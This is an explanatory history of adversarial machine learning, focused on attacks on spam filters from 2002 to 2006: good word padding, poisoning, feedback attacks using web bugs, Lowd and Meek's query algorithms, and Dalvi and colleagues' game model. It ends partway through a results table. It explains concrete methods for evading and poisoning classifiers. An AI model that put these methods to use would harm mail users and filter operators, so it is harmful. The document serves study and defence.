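# Adversarial examples in machine learning: the first studies of 2004 to 2006 and the growth of the field after 2013

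## Classifiers, adversarial inputs and a short chronology

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained classifier get it wrong. It may be a spam email with a few innocent words added at the bottom, or a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks like these on learning systems, and of defences against them.

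A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class by a rule learned from examples labelled with their correct classes. Much of the early work concerned email, where the classes are spam and legitimate. The program works on a list of features, which are measurable properties such as whether the word "free" occurs, rather than on the message as a reader sees it. In training, a learning algorithm picks, from a family of possible rules, the one with the smallest total error on the labelled examples. Testing the rule on a separate set of labelled examples, the test set, then gives an estimate of how well it will do on inputs not used in training.

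In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek built filters from the mail of volunteer Hotmail users. They had 500,000 labelled messages from before May 2004 for training and tuning, and 10,000 messages from the first eight days of May for testing. The features were the words and other tokens in the subject line and body, plus properties of the message headers. After dropping features that occurred fewer than ten times, they had just under 290,000.

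Such a filter can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a spam message that gets through, and a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks. Making the filter stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

### The assumption that an adversary breaks

Testing a classifier on held-out mail indicates how it will perform on next week's mail only if the two are similar. Many learning methods therefore assume that the training data and the data the classifier later receives come from the same probability distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption in *The security of machine learning*. It justifies choosing a rule by its errors on the training set, since the future data are not yet available.

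Data often drift for ordinary reasons, and some learning methods can cope with this. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that these methods allow the source of the data to change over time, but do not allow that change to depend on the classifier. But spammers change their messages because of the filter. In their formal model, innocent messages keep coming from the same distribution as before, while the adversary rewrites the malicious ones in response to the current classifier.

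This makes a good test score a weaker guarantee than it looks. Lowd and Meek tested the filters fairly carefully on Hotmail data, using later messages from users whose mail was not in the training set. But no spammer had written those messages in response to the filters, which were not yet in service.

### A linear classifier and six words

The simplest filters are linear classifiers. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, adds up the weights of the features present, and compares the sum with a threshold. Let $x_i$ be 1 if word $i$ occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, let $w_i$ be the weight of that word, and let $T$ be the threshold. The filter labels the message spam if

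$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > T.$$

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the distance between the sum and the threshold the "gap". For a blocked message, the gap is the amount of weight an attacker has to remove.

The weights can come from several training methods. The one most common in spam filters of the time was naive Bayes, which starts from the odds that a message is spam given the words in it. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before anyone looks at the message, multiplied by how much likelier its contents are in spam than in legitimate mail. The "naive" part is the assumption that, within each class, words occur independently of one another, so that the probability of the whole message is the product of the probabilities of its features. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-odds:

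$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}.$$

Each term in the sum comes from counting how often a word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The word's weight is positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail.

Here is a filter with six words and invented frequencies. The logarithms are to base 2, so each extra point doubles the odds of spam. In this example, half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero.

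| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refinance | 16% | 1% | +4 |
| free | 16% | 4% | +2 |
| click | 12% | 6% | +1 |
| report | 2% | 4% | −1 |
| seminar | 1% | 4% | −2 |
| attached | 1% | 8% | −3 |

Suppose the owner of the filter would rather see some spam than lose real mail, and sets the threshold at 3, which means odds of 8 to 1. A message with "refinance", "free" and "click" scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, or 128 to 1, and the filter blocks it with a gap of 4. The spammer adds "attached". The score drops to 4, still too high. The spammer adds "seminar" as well, the score drops to 2, and the message goes through with every word of the sales pitch intact. (Strictly, the absence of a word is evidence too. With frequencies this low, each missing word moves the score by less than a quarter of a point, and both verdicts stay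 the same.)

This is a good word attack, which adds words typical of legitimate mail so that a filter lets spam through. It works because, under the independence assumption, a word adds the same amount to the score whatever words surround it. A human reader would not take "seminar" at the foot of a loan advertisement as a sign of innocence, but it still counts for −2. A spammer who has found a few good words can therefore paste them under any message. The spammer can also misspell suspicious words to avoid their positive weights. In a similar toy example in the lecture *Wild Patterns*, Biggio (2025) misspelled two suspicious words, which removed 3 points, and added "campus", which removed 4 more, lowering the score from 6 to −1.

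Real filters spread the weight over more than six words. In the naive Bayes filter that Lowd and Meek trained, the feature that most strongly indicated legitimate mail supplied about 13% of the weight needed to get the median blocked spam past the threshold. Two words would not have been enough for a typical message, but the same calculation applies with more words.

### Curved boundaries and the gradient

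A support vector machine also separates two classes, and it picks the boundary that leaves the widest margin between itself and the nearest training examples. In its plain form it is one more linear classifier, with weights and a threshold. In its more flexible form it scores an input $x$ by how similar it is to certain stored training examples $x_i$, the support vectors:

$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,k(x, x_i) + b.$$

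The function $k$, called a kernel, measures similarity and allows the boundary between the classes to curve. The label $y_i$ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for an innocent one, $\alpha_i$ is that example's weight, and $b$ is a constant. Similarity to known spam raises a message's score, and similarity to known legitimate mail lowers it.

A neural network produces a curved boundary between classes by stacking layers of units. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the features and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as one that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and a final unit gives the score. A deep network has many such layers.

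In either of these, the word "free" need not have a fixed weight. It might raise the score of one message and lower that of another, depending on what else is there, so an attacker can no longer read off a list of good words that works for every message. The attacker can still examine one message at a time, raising one feature by a tiny amount while holding the rest fixed and measuring how much the score changes per unit. These rates, one for each feature, form the gradient of the score with respect to the input. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest, so a small change in the opposite direction lowers it fastest.

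For a linear classifier the gradient is simply the list of weights. In the six-word filter it is (4, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3) for every message. For a network with one hidden layer of $m$ squashing units, the chain rule of calculus gives the entry for feature $i$, in the notation of Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, as

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(x)\,(1-g(x))\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\delta_k(x)\,(1-\delta_k(x))\,v_{ki}.$$

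Here $v_{ki}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to hidden unit $k$, $\delta_k(x)$ is the output of that unit, and $w_k$ is its weight in the final sum. Because $g$ and $\delta_k$ depend on $x$, the gradient changes from one input to the next, but it still takes little computation. Training a neural network already involves following a gradient, and an attacker does the same but changes the example instead of the weights.

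The attacker then computes the gradient, shifts the input a little in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats from the new point. The total change, called the perturbation, must be limited, or the attacker could just replace the spam with a real letter from a colleague. Biggio and colleagues write the task as minimising $g(x)$ subject to $d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$, where $x^0$ is the original input and $d$ is a measure of distance. When that measure is a mathematical norm, the limit is a norm bound. If the score is a nonlinear function of the input, the procedure can fail because it may reach a point where no small change lowers the score further, but the score is still above the threshold.

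Gradients suit pictures better than words. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but an email cannot contain three tenths of "seminar".

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a classifier that has finished learning. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data from which the classifier learns. Suppose the six-word filter retrains every month, and a spammer sends the filter's users harmless-looking messages that mention "refinance". If these raise the word's share of legitimate training mail from 1% to 4%, its weight falls from +4 to +2. The original advertisement now starts with a score of 5 instead of 7, and adding "attached" alone is enough to get it through. The attack works only if the filter treats the planted messages as legitimate mail, which careful labelling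 by hand can sometimes prevent. Poisoning can also make a filter block legitimate mail, perhaps until its owner turns it off.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology guide, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. Anything in between is gray-box. Against the six-word filter, a white-box spammer reads the table and does the sums. A black-box spammer opens an account with the same mail provider, finds a message that the filter only just blocks, and adds one word at a time to see which words get it delivered.

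Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who cannot see inside the target classifier. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, trains a substitute classifier on it, and computes the gradients of the substitute. This relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another.

The white-box attacker is often unrealistic, and researchers study it mainly because it shows how badly a system can fail. The black-box label, in contrast, can understate what an attacker knows. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) observe that even an attacker with no inside knowledge knows what the system is for and must know roughly which features matter. For example, padding a virus with code that never runs does not help it evade a detector that watches what programs do when they run. A threat model is a statement of what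 the attacker wants, knows and can change, and a claim that a classifier is secure means little without one.

### From 2004 to the present

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary with full knowledge of it. In 2005 Lowd and Meek assumed an attacker without that knowledge and asked how much the attacker could learn by sending queries. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks on learning systems, including both poisoning and evasion. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to construct the altered inputs. Biggio's group worked on malware detection, while Christian Szegedy's worked on deep networks for images and gave adversarial examples their name. From 2014 onwards, researchers developed faster attacks and training methods meant to resist them, proposed many defences that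 others broke, and disputed whether the field had begun in 2014. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples until September 2025. The list had reached 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages* (2026), which announced a continuation of it. The field became large only after 2013, although Dalvi and colleagues had described the basic problem in 2004 for filters already in everyday use.

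## Tests of adding innocent words to spam, 2002 to 2006

Paul Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, argued that spammers could not beat a statistical filter by adding innocent words, because the words that count as innocent differ for each recipient. Graham was a programmer whose essay "A Plan for Spam", published that August, had inspired several new filters. In Graham's design each user has a separate filter, which learns from the mail that this user keeps and throws away. The filter estimates for every word the probability $p$ that a message containing it is spam. It then picks the fifteen words in a message whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

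$$P(\text{spam}) = \frac{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15}}{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}.$$

The filter blocks the message if the result is above 0.9. Neutral words such as "onion" have a $p$ near 0.5, so adding any number of them cannot push "viagra" out of the fifteen. Only words much more common in the recipient's real mail than in spam would help the spammer, such as the names of friends and relatives or terms from the recipient's work. Graham thought spammers could not find these out.

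Spammers padded their messages anyway. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, described spam with random dictionary words or passages from books and news stories at the bottom, and judged the effect of the random words "mostly a wash". Delio (2004), in *Random Acts of Spamness*, quoted Anthony Baxter, a developer of the free filter SpamBayes, who estimated that at least half of the spam he looked at now contained a paragraph or two of gibberish. Some of it may instead have been meant to evade filters that recognise copies of known spam by a hash, a short digest of the text. Steve Linford of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus called the gibberish a "hash buster".

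Companies that sold spam filters disagreed about whether padding worked, and Graham-Cumming (2006) noted in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that each company's opinion favored its own product. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that added words got spam past Bayesian ones. The trade used "Bayesian" for naive Bayes filters and their relatives. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that the trick had little or no effect. Graham, who also had a Bayesian filter, agreed. John Graham-Cumming had a stake too, since he had written the free Bayesian filter POPFile, but he had spent some time trying to break it.

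### Ten thousand messages to one user

At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile. In the first, the attacker had no feedback and added random words to a short spam message. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

The other attack used feedback from a web bug in each message. A web bug is a small remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches when it displays the message, so the sender learns that the message arrived. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 messages with different random words to a single user and trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in those that got through. This produced a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter. Blocking remote images stops the attack, and Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, was relieved that Microsoft's Outlook Express had begun blocking them from senders outside the user's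 address book.

The words that got spam past Graham-Cumming's filter included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a mailing list for Python programmers, saw this as a point in favour of personal filters. Peters suggested that Graham-Cumming might once have attended a conference at a Marriott in Berkshire. The words would then count as innocent in Graham-Cumming's filter but in hardly anyone else's.

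Another participant asked why Graham-Cumming had used 10,000 messages when his web pages and public postings were full of suitable words. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied that he had tried this too, and that about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address online were "pure ham" to his filter (ham is the filter builders' word for legitimate mail). The method was less effective than the web bugs, but it was practical because spammers already ran programs that collected addresses from web pages. This weakens Graham's argument, which assumed that a stranger could not learn a recipient's vocabulary. Peters had seen a few spam messages that quoted the recipient's own mailing-list post in full. Peters thought such messages would get past the filter, but that they cost more to send than bulk mail and would mostly annoy the people who opened them.

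### Common English words

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested an attack that requires no knowledge of the recipient, only a guess that the recipient writes English. They used two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, and drew 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They trained SpamBayes on all the messages and CRM114 only on those it misclassified, as its documentation recommended. The test message was a very short advertisement for spyware removal, which both filters caught. Wittel and Wu padded it with 10 to 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length. They took the words from a dictionary in one run and, in another, from a list of common English words after removing those that looked typical of spam.

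CRM114 caught every version. It scores sequences of words as well as single words, and adding common words pushed its score further towards spam. Wittel and Wu suspected that the padding contained sequences that CRM114 had learned to associate with spam.

SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. With 100 common words, it accepted 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate, and with 200 it accepted all of them. Dictionary words also worked, but the attack needed about four times as many. When Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to the training data, SpamBayes still accepted 735 versions with 100 common words. Graham-Cumming later wrote in a review that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes. This overstates the attack's success, because at 50 words the filter accepted none of the versions and labeled 984 of them unsure.

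The developers of SpamBayes were sceptical. In a thread on their mailing list, *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Pitt (2004) objected that the test message had almost no headers. Real mail picks up header lines from the servers it passes through, and SpamBayes uses them as evidence. Pitt also suspected that 3,000 public messages contained many more common words than one person's mail. In the same thread, Epler (2004) looked up the 100 most common English words in a personal SpamBayes database and found that few were more than slight evidence that a message was innocent. Meyer (2004) added that testing on a mixture of collections was a bad idea, and wrote a script to repeat the experiment.

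Meyer ran the script first on public mail like that in the paper, then on Meyer's own mail. The table gives the number of versions, out of 1,000, that SpamBayes accepted as legitimate. The number it labeled unsure is in brackets, and it labeled the rest spam.

| Common words added | Wittel and Wu, public mail | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, own mail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 (984) | 319 (674) | 0 (343) |
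| 100 | 943 (57) | 781 (219) | 0 (495) |
| 200 | 1,000 (0) | 986 (14) | 0 (613) |
| 400 | 1,000 (0) | 975 (25) | 0 (827) |

The attack worked when SpamBayes was trained on public mail, but after training on Meyer's own mail the filter never accepted any version of the message, at any length or under any of the three training methods Meyer tried. The test message had the same missing headers in both runs, so the headers cannot explain the difference, but the training mail can. The padding also had to lower the spam score less after training on public mail, because the unpadded advertisement scored only 0.93, against 0.998 after training on Meyer's mail. This evidence comes from one person's mailbox, but it is what Graham's argument predicts for a personal filter.

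### Making ordinary words look like spam

Graham-Cumming's feedback attack needed thousands of messages for each victim, and spammers had lists of millions of addresses. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, considered this impractical and looked for an attack that would affect every English speaker's filter at once. Their attack also had a different goal, which was to make the filter block legitimate mail after learning from spam padded with innocent words. This makes it a poisoning attack.

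They used a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. They added 102 words to each spam message, two in the subject line and 100 in the body, drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. They then tested a naive Bayes filter by ten-fold cross-validation, each time training it on nine tenths of the mail and testing it on the rest.

Precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, which implies that the filter went from blocking about 90 of the legitimate messages to blocking about 235. In a second version of the filter, which ignored uninformative words, precision fell from 94.5% to 84.5%, and the implied number of legitimate messages blocked rose from about 30 to about 90.

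Suppose, for example, that "paper" occurs in 4% of a user's legitimate mail and 1% of the spam. It is four times as common in legitimate mail, so its presence is evidence that a message is legitimate. If spammers add 100 random words from a list of 1,000 to each message, "paper" will occur in about 10% of spam and become evidence of spam instead. The same happens to hundreds of other ordinary words, and a legitimate message contains many of them.

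The attack made spam less likely to get through, raising the filter's catch rate from 99.6% to 100%. Stern and colleagues compared the spammers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All the biggest senders would have to pad their mail for the attack to work, but any one of them could get more mail delivered by leaving the padding out. Filters that had already learned from years of clean mail would also change slowly. The researchers proposed a defence that would pull the probability of any word a stranger could guess towards 0.5, while leaving the probabilities of names and words about personal interests unchanged.

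The SpamAssassin project included the method in a presentation that September, describing it as an attack "that does work" (SpamAssassin, 2004). But in *interesting paper*, a message about new research on poisoning SpamBayes, Mason (2008) reported not having seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since the report.

### Good word attacks on a shared filter

Lowd and Meek ran the most thorough of these tests in 2005, on the 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Each volunteer had labelled too few messages to train a personal filter, so the researchers trained one filter on everybody's mail. This removed the protection that Graham had counted on, because a word that is innocent for one user of a shared filter is innocent for all of them. Graham had recommended something similar in 2002, when he urged AOL and Microsoft to start their customers off with filters trained on all users' mail,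 because many customers would never train their own.

Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, a method also known as logistic regression. Both are linear classifiers, but maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible, instead of setting each one separately. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, maximum entropy let through 31% less spam. (The 10% is partly an artefact, because users mislabel messages and disagree about what spam is. At 5% the filters were even easier to attack.)

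To compare the two, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message lay exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 will then get half of the blocked spam through. They first considered passive attacks, in which the spammer has no access to the filter and can only guess which words are good.

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because their average weight was positive in both filters. Most email was spam by then, and so much of it contained random words that the filters had learned to count them as evidence of spam. Pitt had predicted this in the discussion of Wittel and Wu's results. Frequent English words helped a little, but for most of the lists that Lowd and Meek tried, a spammer would have needed more than 1,000 of them.

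Spammers can guess better by comparing ordinary text with spam, which is easy to obtain. Lowd and Meek compared word frequencies in ordinary English text with those in a public archive of spam from April 2004, and chose the words most typical of the ordinary text. When they used news articles from 1987, 112 such words were enough against naive Bayes. When they used 1992 postings from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, 149 were enough against maximum entropy. But the best list against each filter was the worst against the other. With the lists swapped, naive Bayes required 257 words and maximum entropy 735, and a spammer without feedback would not know which list to use. Lowd and Meek calculated these numbers from average weights instead of sending padded messages through the filters.

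In an active attack, the spammer can send test messages and see how the filter labels them. The simpler of the two algorithms, First-N, starts with one legitimate message and one spam message. It removes words from the legitimate message and adds words from the spam, one at a time, until the filter labels the message as spam, which leaves a message that is only just spam. The spammer then adds dictionary words to this message, testing each one separately. Any word that changes the label back to legitimate is a good word.

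Best-N then finds the strongest of these words. It adds a spammy word to the borderline message and checks which good words still get the message accepted. Those words must have larger weights than the ones that fail. Repeating this with different spammy words narrows the list. A companion paper by Lowd and Meek worked out the theory of such queries.

The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

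| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive, best list for each filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages past a filter, so 60,000 would be acceptable at that scale. For a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many.

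The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter but much easier to fool in the active attacks. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, nearly two thirds of what the median spam message needed to get through, while the strongest in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of −0.13. The average good word was about equally strong in both. Because the maximum entropy filter has only a few very strong words, a spammer will rarely guess them but will find them by testing.

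Lowd and Meek tried to fix this by retraining the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have helped further but also caused more errors on unaltered mail.

### Retraining as a defence

Lowd and Meek considered several other defences and found only frequent retraining effective. Once spammers overuse a good word, a filter that learns from their messages stops treating it as good. A filter could also look for lists of unrelated words, but spammers can hide the good words in ordinary paragraphs copied from the web. It could give random wrong answers to mislead spammers who send test messages, but they can send more messages and average the results. Lowd and Meek also thought that the game-theoretic defence of Dalvi and colleagues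 relied on unrealistic assumptions about the attacker.

To test this, they split the 10,000 test messages in half. In one half, they padded each spam message with words from a list of 1,000 good words until it got past the filter. If a message was still blocked after 100 added words, they left it as it was. They then retrained the filters on the original data plus this half, duplicating the new messages to give them more weight, and measured the results on the other half.

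Before retraining, adding First-N words made the naive Bayes filter block 63% less spam, and adding Best-N words made it block 87% less. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less with either list. After retraining, both filters blocked within 1.4% of the amount of spam they had blocked before any attack, whether or not the messages contained good words.

This is a good result for a fairly easy case. The filter's owner had thousands of correctly labelled messages from the attack, and Lowd and Meek chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on the test data. They also did not repeat the search for good words on the retrained filter, although a real spammer surely would. They called the experiment preliminary and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Graham-Cumming's review credited retraining with stopping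 all the types of attack in the paper, but Lowd and Meek had tested it only against the active attacks.

The attack by Stern and colleagues also requires the filter to be retrained on padded spam. If the padding consists of ordinary words, the filter may learn to distrust them and begin to block legitimate mail. Wittel and Wu had called for a study of how this affects false positives. Lowd and Meek reported only how much spam the retrained filters blocked, so their experiment does not show how serious the problem is.

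### Graham-Cumming's verdict

For the 2006 review, Graham-Cumming also tested a new attack of his own, in which a spammer floods a Bayesian filter with messages that contain only a made-up word, such as HLAHEJGE. Each real word then occurs in a smaller share of the spam, so all spam begins to look more innocent. Graham-Cumming used a filter that retrained itself on every message, and tested it on 6,658 legitimate and 3,417 spam messages from his own mail. The filter caught 99.80% of the spam at first, and just under 97% after 341,700 one-word messages. The flood got 101 more spam messages delivered, but took more than 3,000 extra messages for each one. It also slightly improved the filter's treatment of legitimate mail.

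An attack that took much less effort followed in July. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, exploited POPFile's counting of every repetition of a word. In one user's filter, the word "one" had a probability of 0.536 of indicating legitimate mail and 0.464 of indicating spam, which is almost neutral. Each occurrence multiplied the odds that the message was legitimate by only 1.15, but a thousand occurrences multiplied them by about $10^{62}$. This far outweighed the original advertisement's odds of less than 6,000 to 1 in favour of spam, so the message passed the filter. In the databases of long-time POPFile users, between 50% and 80% of the most common English words counted as evidence of legitimate mail, so a spammer who picked one of them at random could expect to succeed about that often. A simple remedy was for POPFile to limit how many times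 it counted a word in one message, or to ignore words that were nearly neutral.

In the February review, Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The POPFile attack was defeatable. His main remedy for the active attacks was to deny spammers any feedback by blocking web bugs and withholding delivery errors, which he considered trivial. That may be true for a filter on one person's computer, but it is harder for a large mail provider with a shared filter, because a spammer can open an account there and see which messages reach the inbox.

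## Spam filtering as a game: Dalvi and colleagues, 2004

Retraining repairs a filter only after spammers have found a way past it. In *Adversarial Classification*, which appeared at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2004, Dalvi and colleagues tried to calculate the spammer's next move and build a response into the filter. They also meant the method for fraud detection, intrusion detection and counter-terrorism. They tested it on spam partly because data were easy to get and because naive Bayes, the classifier they set out to improve, was standard in spam filtering.

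### Payoffs on both sides

The two players are the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner receives a utility $U_C(y_C, y)$ for giving the label $y_C$ to a message whose true class is $y$, where + means spam and − means legitimate. Measuring feature $i$ subtracts $V_i$ from the owner's utility. Reading a word takes almost no computation, so the spam experiments did not test that part of the model.

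The spammer receives $U_A(y_C, y)$ and pays $W(x, x')$ for changing message $x$ into $x'$, which is the sum of the costs of the separate changes. The cost stands for whatever the spammer loses by the change, such as sales from a pitch that no longer reads well. If $A(x)$ is the spammer's disguised version of $x$ and $C$ is the filter, the spammer wants to maximise

$$U_A = \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\,\big[\,U_A(C(A(x)),\,y) - W(x, A(x))\,\big],$$

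and the owner maximises the same kind of sum with $U_C$ in place of $U_A$ and the measuring costs in place of $W$. The spammer cannot alter legitimate mail.

In the experiments, the spammer earned 20 for each spam message that got through and nothing otherwise. The owner earned 1 for each correct label, lost 1 for each missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for each legitimate message blocked. These payoffs are not zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, because blocking a legitimate message hurts the owner but earns the spammer nothing. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) nonetheless list the game as zero-sum in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*.

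The owner's utilities also fix the filter's threshold. Labelling a message as spam pays if the odds that it is spam exceed

$$\frac{U_C(-,-) - U_C(+,-)}{U_C(+,+) - U_C(-,+)}.$$

The ratio is 11/2, or 5.5 to 1, when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail is 10, and about 500 to 1 when the penalty is 1,000.

### One move at a time

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues stated that one always exists in the special case where every disguise is either impossible or costs one unit. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player knows.

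Finding an equilibrium is impractical in general. If six words can each be present or absent, there are 64 possible messages, and a filter can label each one as spam or not, so there are $2^{64}$ possible filters. The best general methods take time exponential in the number of available actions. An equilibrium strategy also assumes that the opponent plays optimally, and the theory does not cover opponents who don't.

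Dalvi and colleagues therefore left equilibrium as an open question and analysed a sequence of single moves, with most of the paper covering only the first three. The owner first trains a naive Bayes filter on clean mail, assuming nobody will tamper with it. The spammer then finds the best disguise against that filter, and the owner replies with the best filter against those disguises.

### The cheapest disguise

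For the spammer's move, suppose that changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x'_i$ lowers the message's log-odds by $\Delta_{i,x'_i}$. Let $\delta_{i,x'_i}$ be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 if not. The cheapest disguise solves an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

$$\min \sum_i \sum_{x'_i} W_i(x_i, x'_i)\,\delta_{i,x'_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \sum_{x'_i} \Delta_{i,x'_i}\,\delta_{i,x'_i} \ge \text{gap}(x), \quad \sum_{x'_i} \delta_{i,x'_i} \le 1.$$

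The first condition requires the changes to close the gap between the message's score and the threshold. The second limits each feature to one new value. The spammer uses the disguise if it costs less than the gain from getting the message through, and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The spammer wants the set of changes that reaches a required total at the lowest total cost. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large instance quickly. To avoid this difficulty, Dalvi and colleagues rounded the log-odds to whole numbers. A program can then build up the answer one feature at a time, in time roughly proportional to the gap multiplied by the number of possible feature values.

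Suppose that the owner of the six-word filter from the first section assigns a utility of −20 to blocking a legitimate message, and that the other utilities are as above. The threshold is then 21/2, or 10.5 to 1, which is 3.4 on the filter's scale. The message with "refinance", "free" and "click" scores 7, which is 3.6 above the threshold, and this rounds up to 4. The spammer can add "attached", "seminar" or "report", and aims to add as few letters as possible. The table gives the fewest letters needed to lower the score by a given number of points, as each word becomes available.

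| Words available | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| attached (3 points, 8 letters) | 8 | 8 | 8 | impossible |
| the same and seminar (2 points, 7 letters) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| the same and report (1 point, 6 letters) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 |

Each entry depends only on the row above it. For the last entry, the spammer can leave out "report" and use 15 letters, or add it for 6 letters and get the remaining 3 points with 8 more, for a total of 14. The shortest disguise is therefore "attached" and "report". A spammer who took the strongest words first would have chosen "attached" and "seminar", which use one more letter. If every word counts equally, whatever its length, taking the strongest first is always right.

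### Adding up the possible originals

The owner's reply starts from the fact that the spammer changes only one of the probabilities in the filter, the probability of seeing a given message $x'$ if it is spam. Some spammer must have written an original $x$ and disguised it as $x'$, or written $x'$ and left it alone. The new probability adds up all of these originals:

$$P_A(x' \mid +) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid +).$$

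Suppose the filter receives a message with "refinance", "free", "click", "attached" and "report". Plain naive Bayes gives odds of about 8 to 1 that it is spam, which is below the threshold, and delivers it. But the spammer would also have sent this message if he had started from any of three others: the version with only "report", the version with only "attached", or the version with neither. "Attached" is absent from 99% of spam and "report" from 98%, so the version with only "report" is 99 times as common as spam that had both words from the start, the version with only "attached" 49 times, and the version with neither 4,851 times. Counting all four possible originals makes the probability of receiving this message from a spammer 5,000 times as high as before. The odds rise to about 41,000 to 1, and the filter blocks the message.

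With a real vocabulary, the number of possible originals is enormous. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if a spammer would turn $x$ into $x'$ by several changes, then a message with some of those changes already made would also end up as $x'$. The filter can therefore undo one change at a time and add up the probabilities of only those originals. The total is too low, but it was accurate enough in the experiments. In the example, this method multiplies the old probability by 149 instead of 5,000, and the filter still blocks the message.

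Oddly, the formula makes the adversary-aware filter deliver the original advertisement with no words added. In the model, no spammer would send that version because they could easily disguise it, so its probability under spam is zero.

### Results on two collections of mail

Ling-Spam, the larger of the two test collections, came from a mailing list for linguists. It contained 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, about a sixth of the total. Email-Data had 642 legitimate messages, all about conferences or jobs, and 789 spam messages. Dalvi and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation on both and tested three ways of disguising spam.

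In the add-words scenario, each added word cost the spammer 1, so the spammer could gain from a disguise of up to about 20 words. In the add-length scenario, each added character cost 0.1, so the limit was about 200 characters. In the synonym scenario, the spammer could only replace existing words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, at a cost of 1 per replacement.

The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam got through the filter and, in brackets, how many legitimate messages it blocked. Each column corresponds to a different penalty for blocking a legitimate message.

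| Filter and mail | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes, unaltered | 94 (2) | 124 (1) | 165 (1) |
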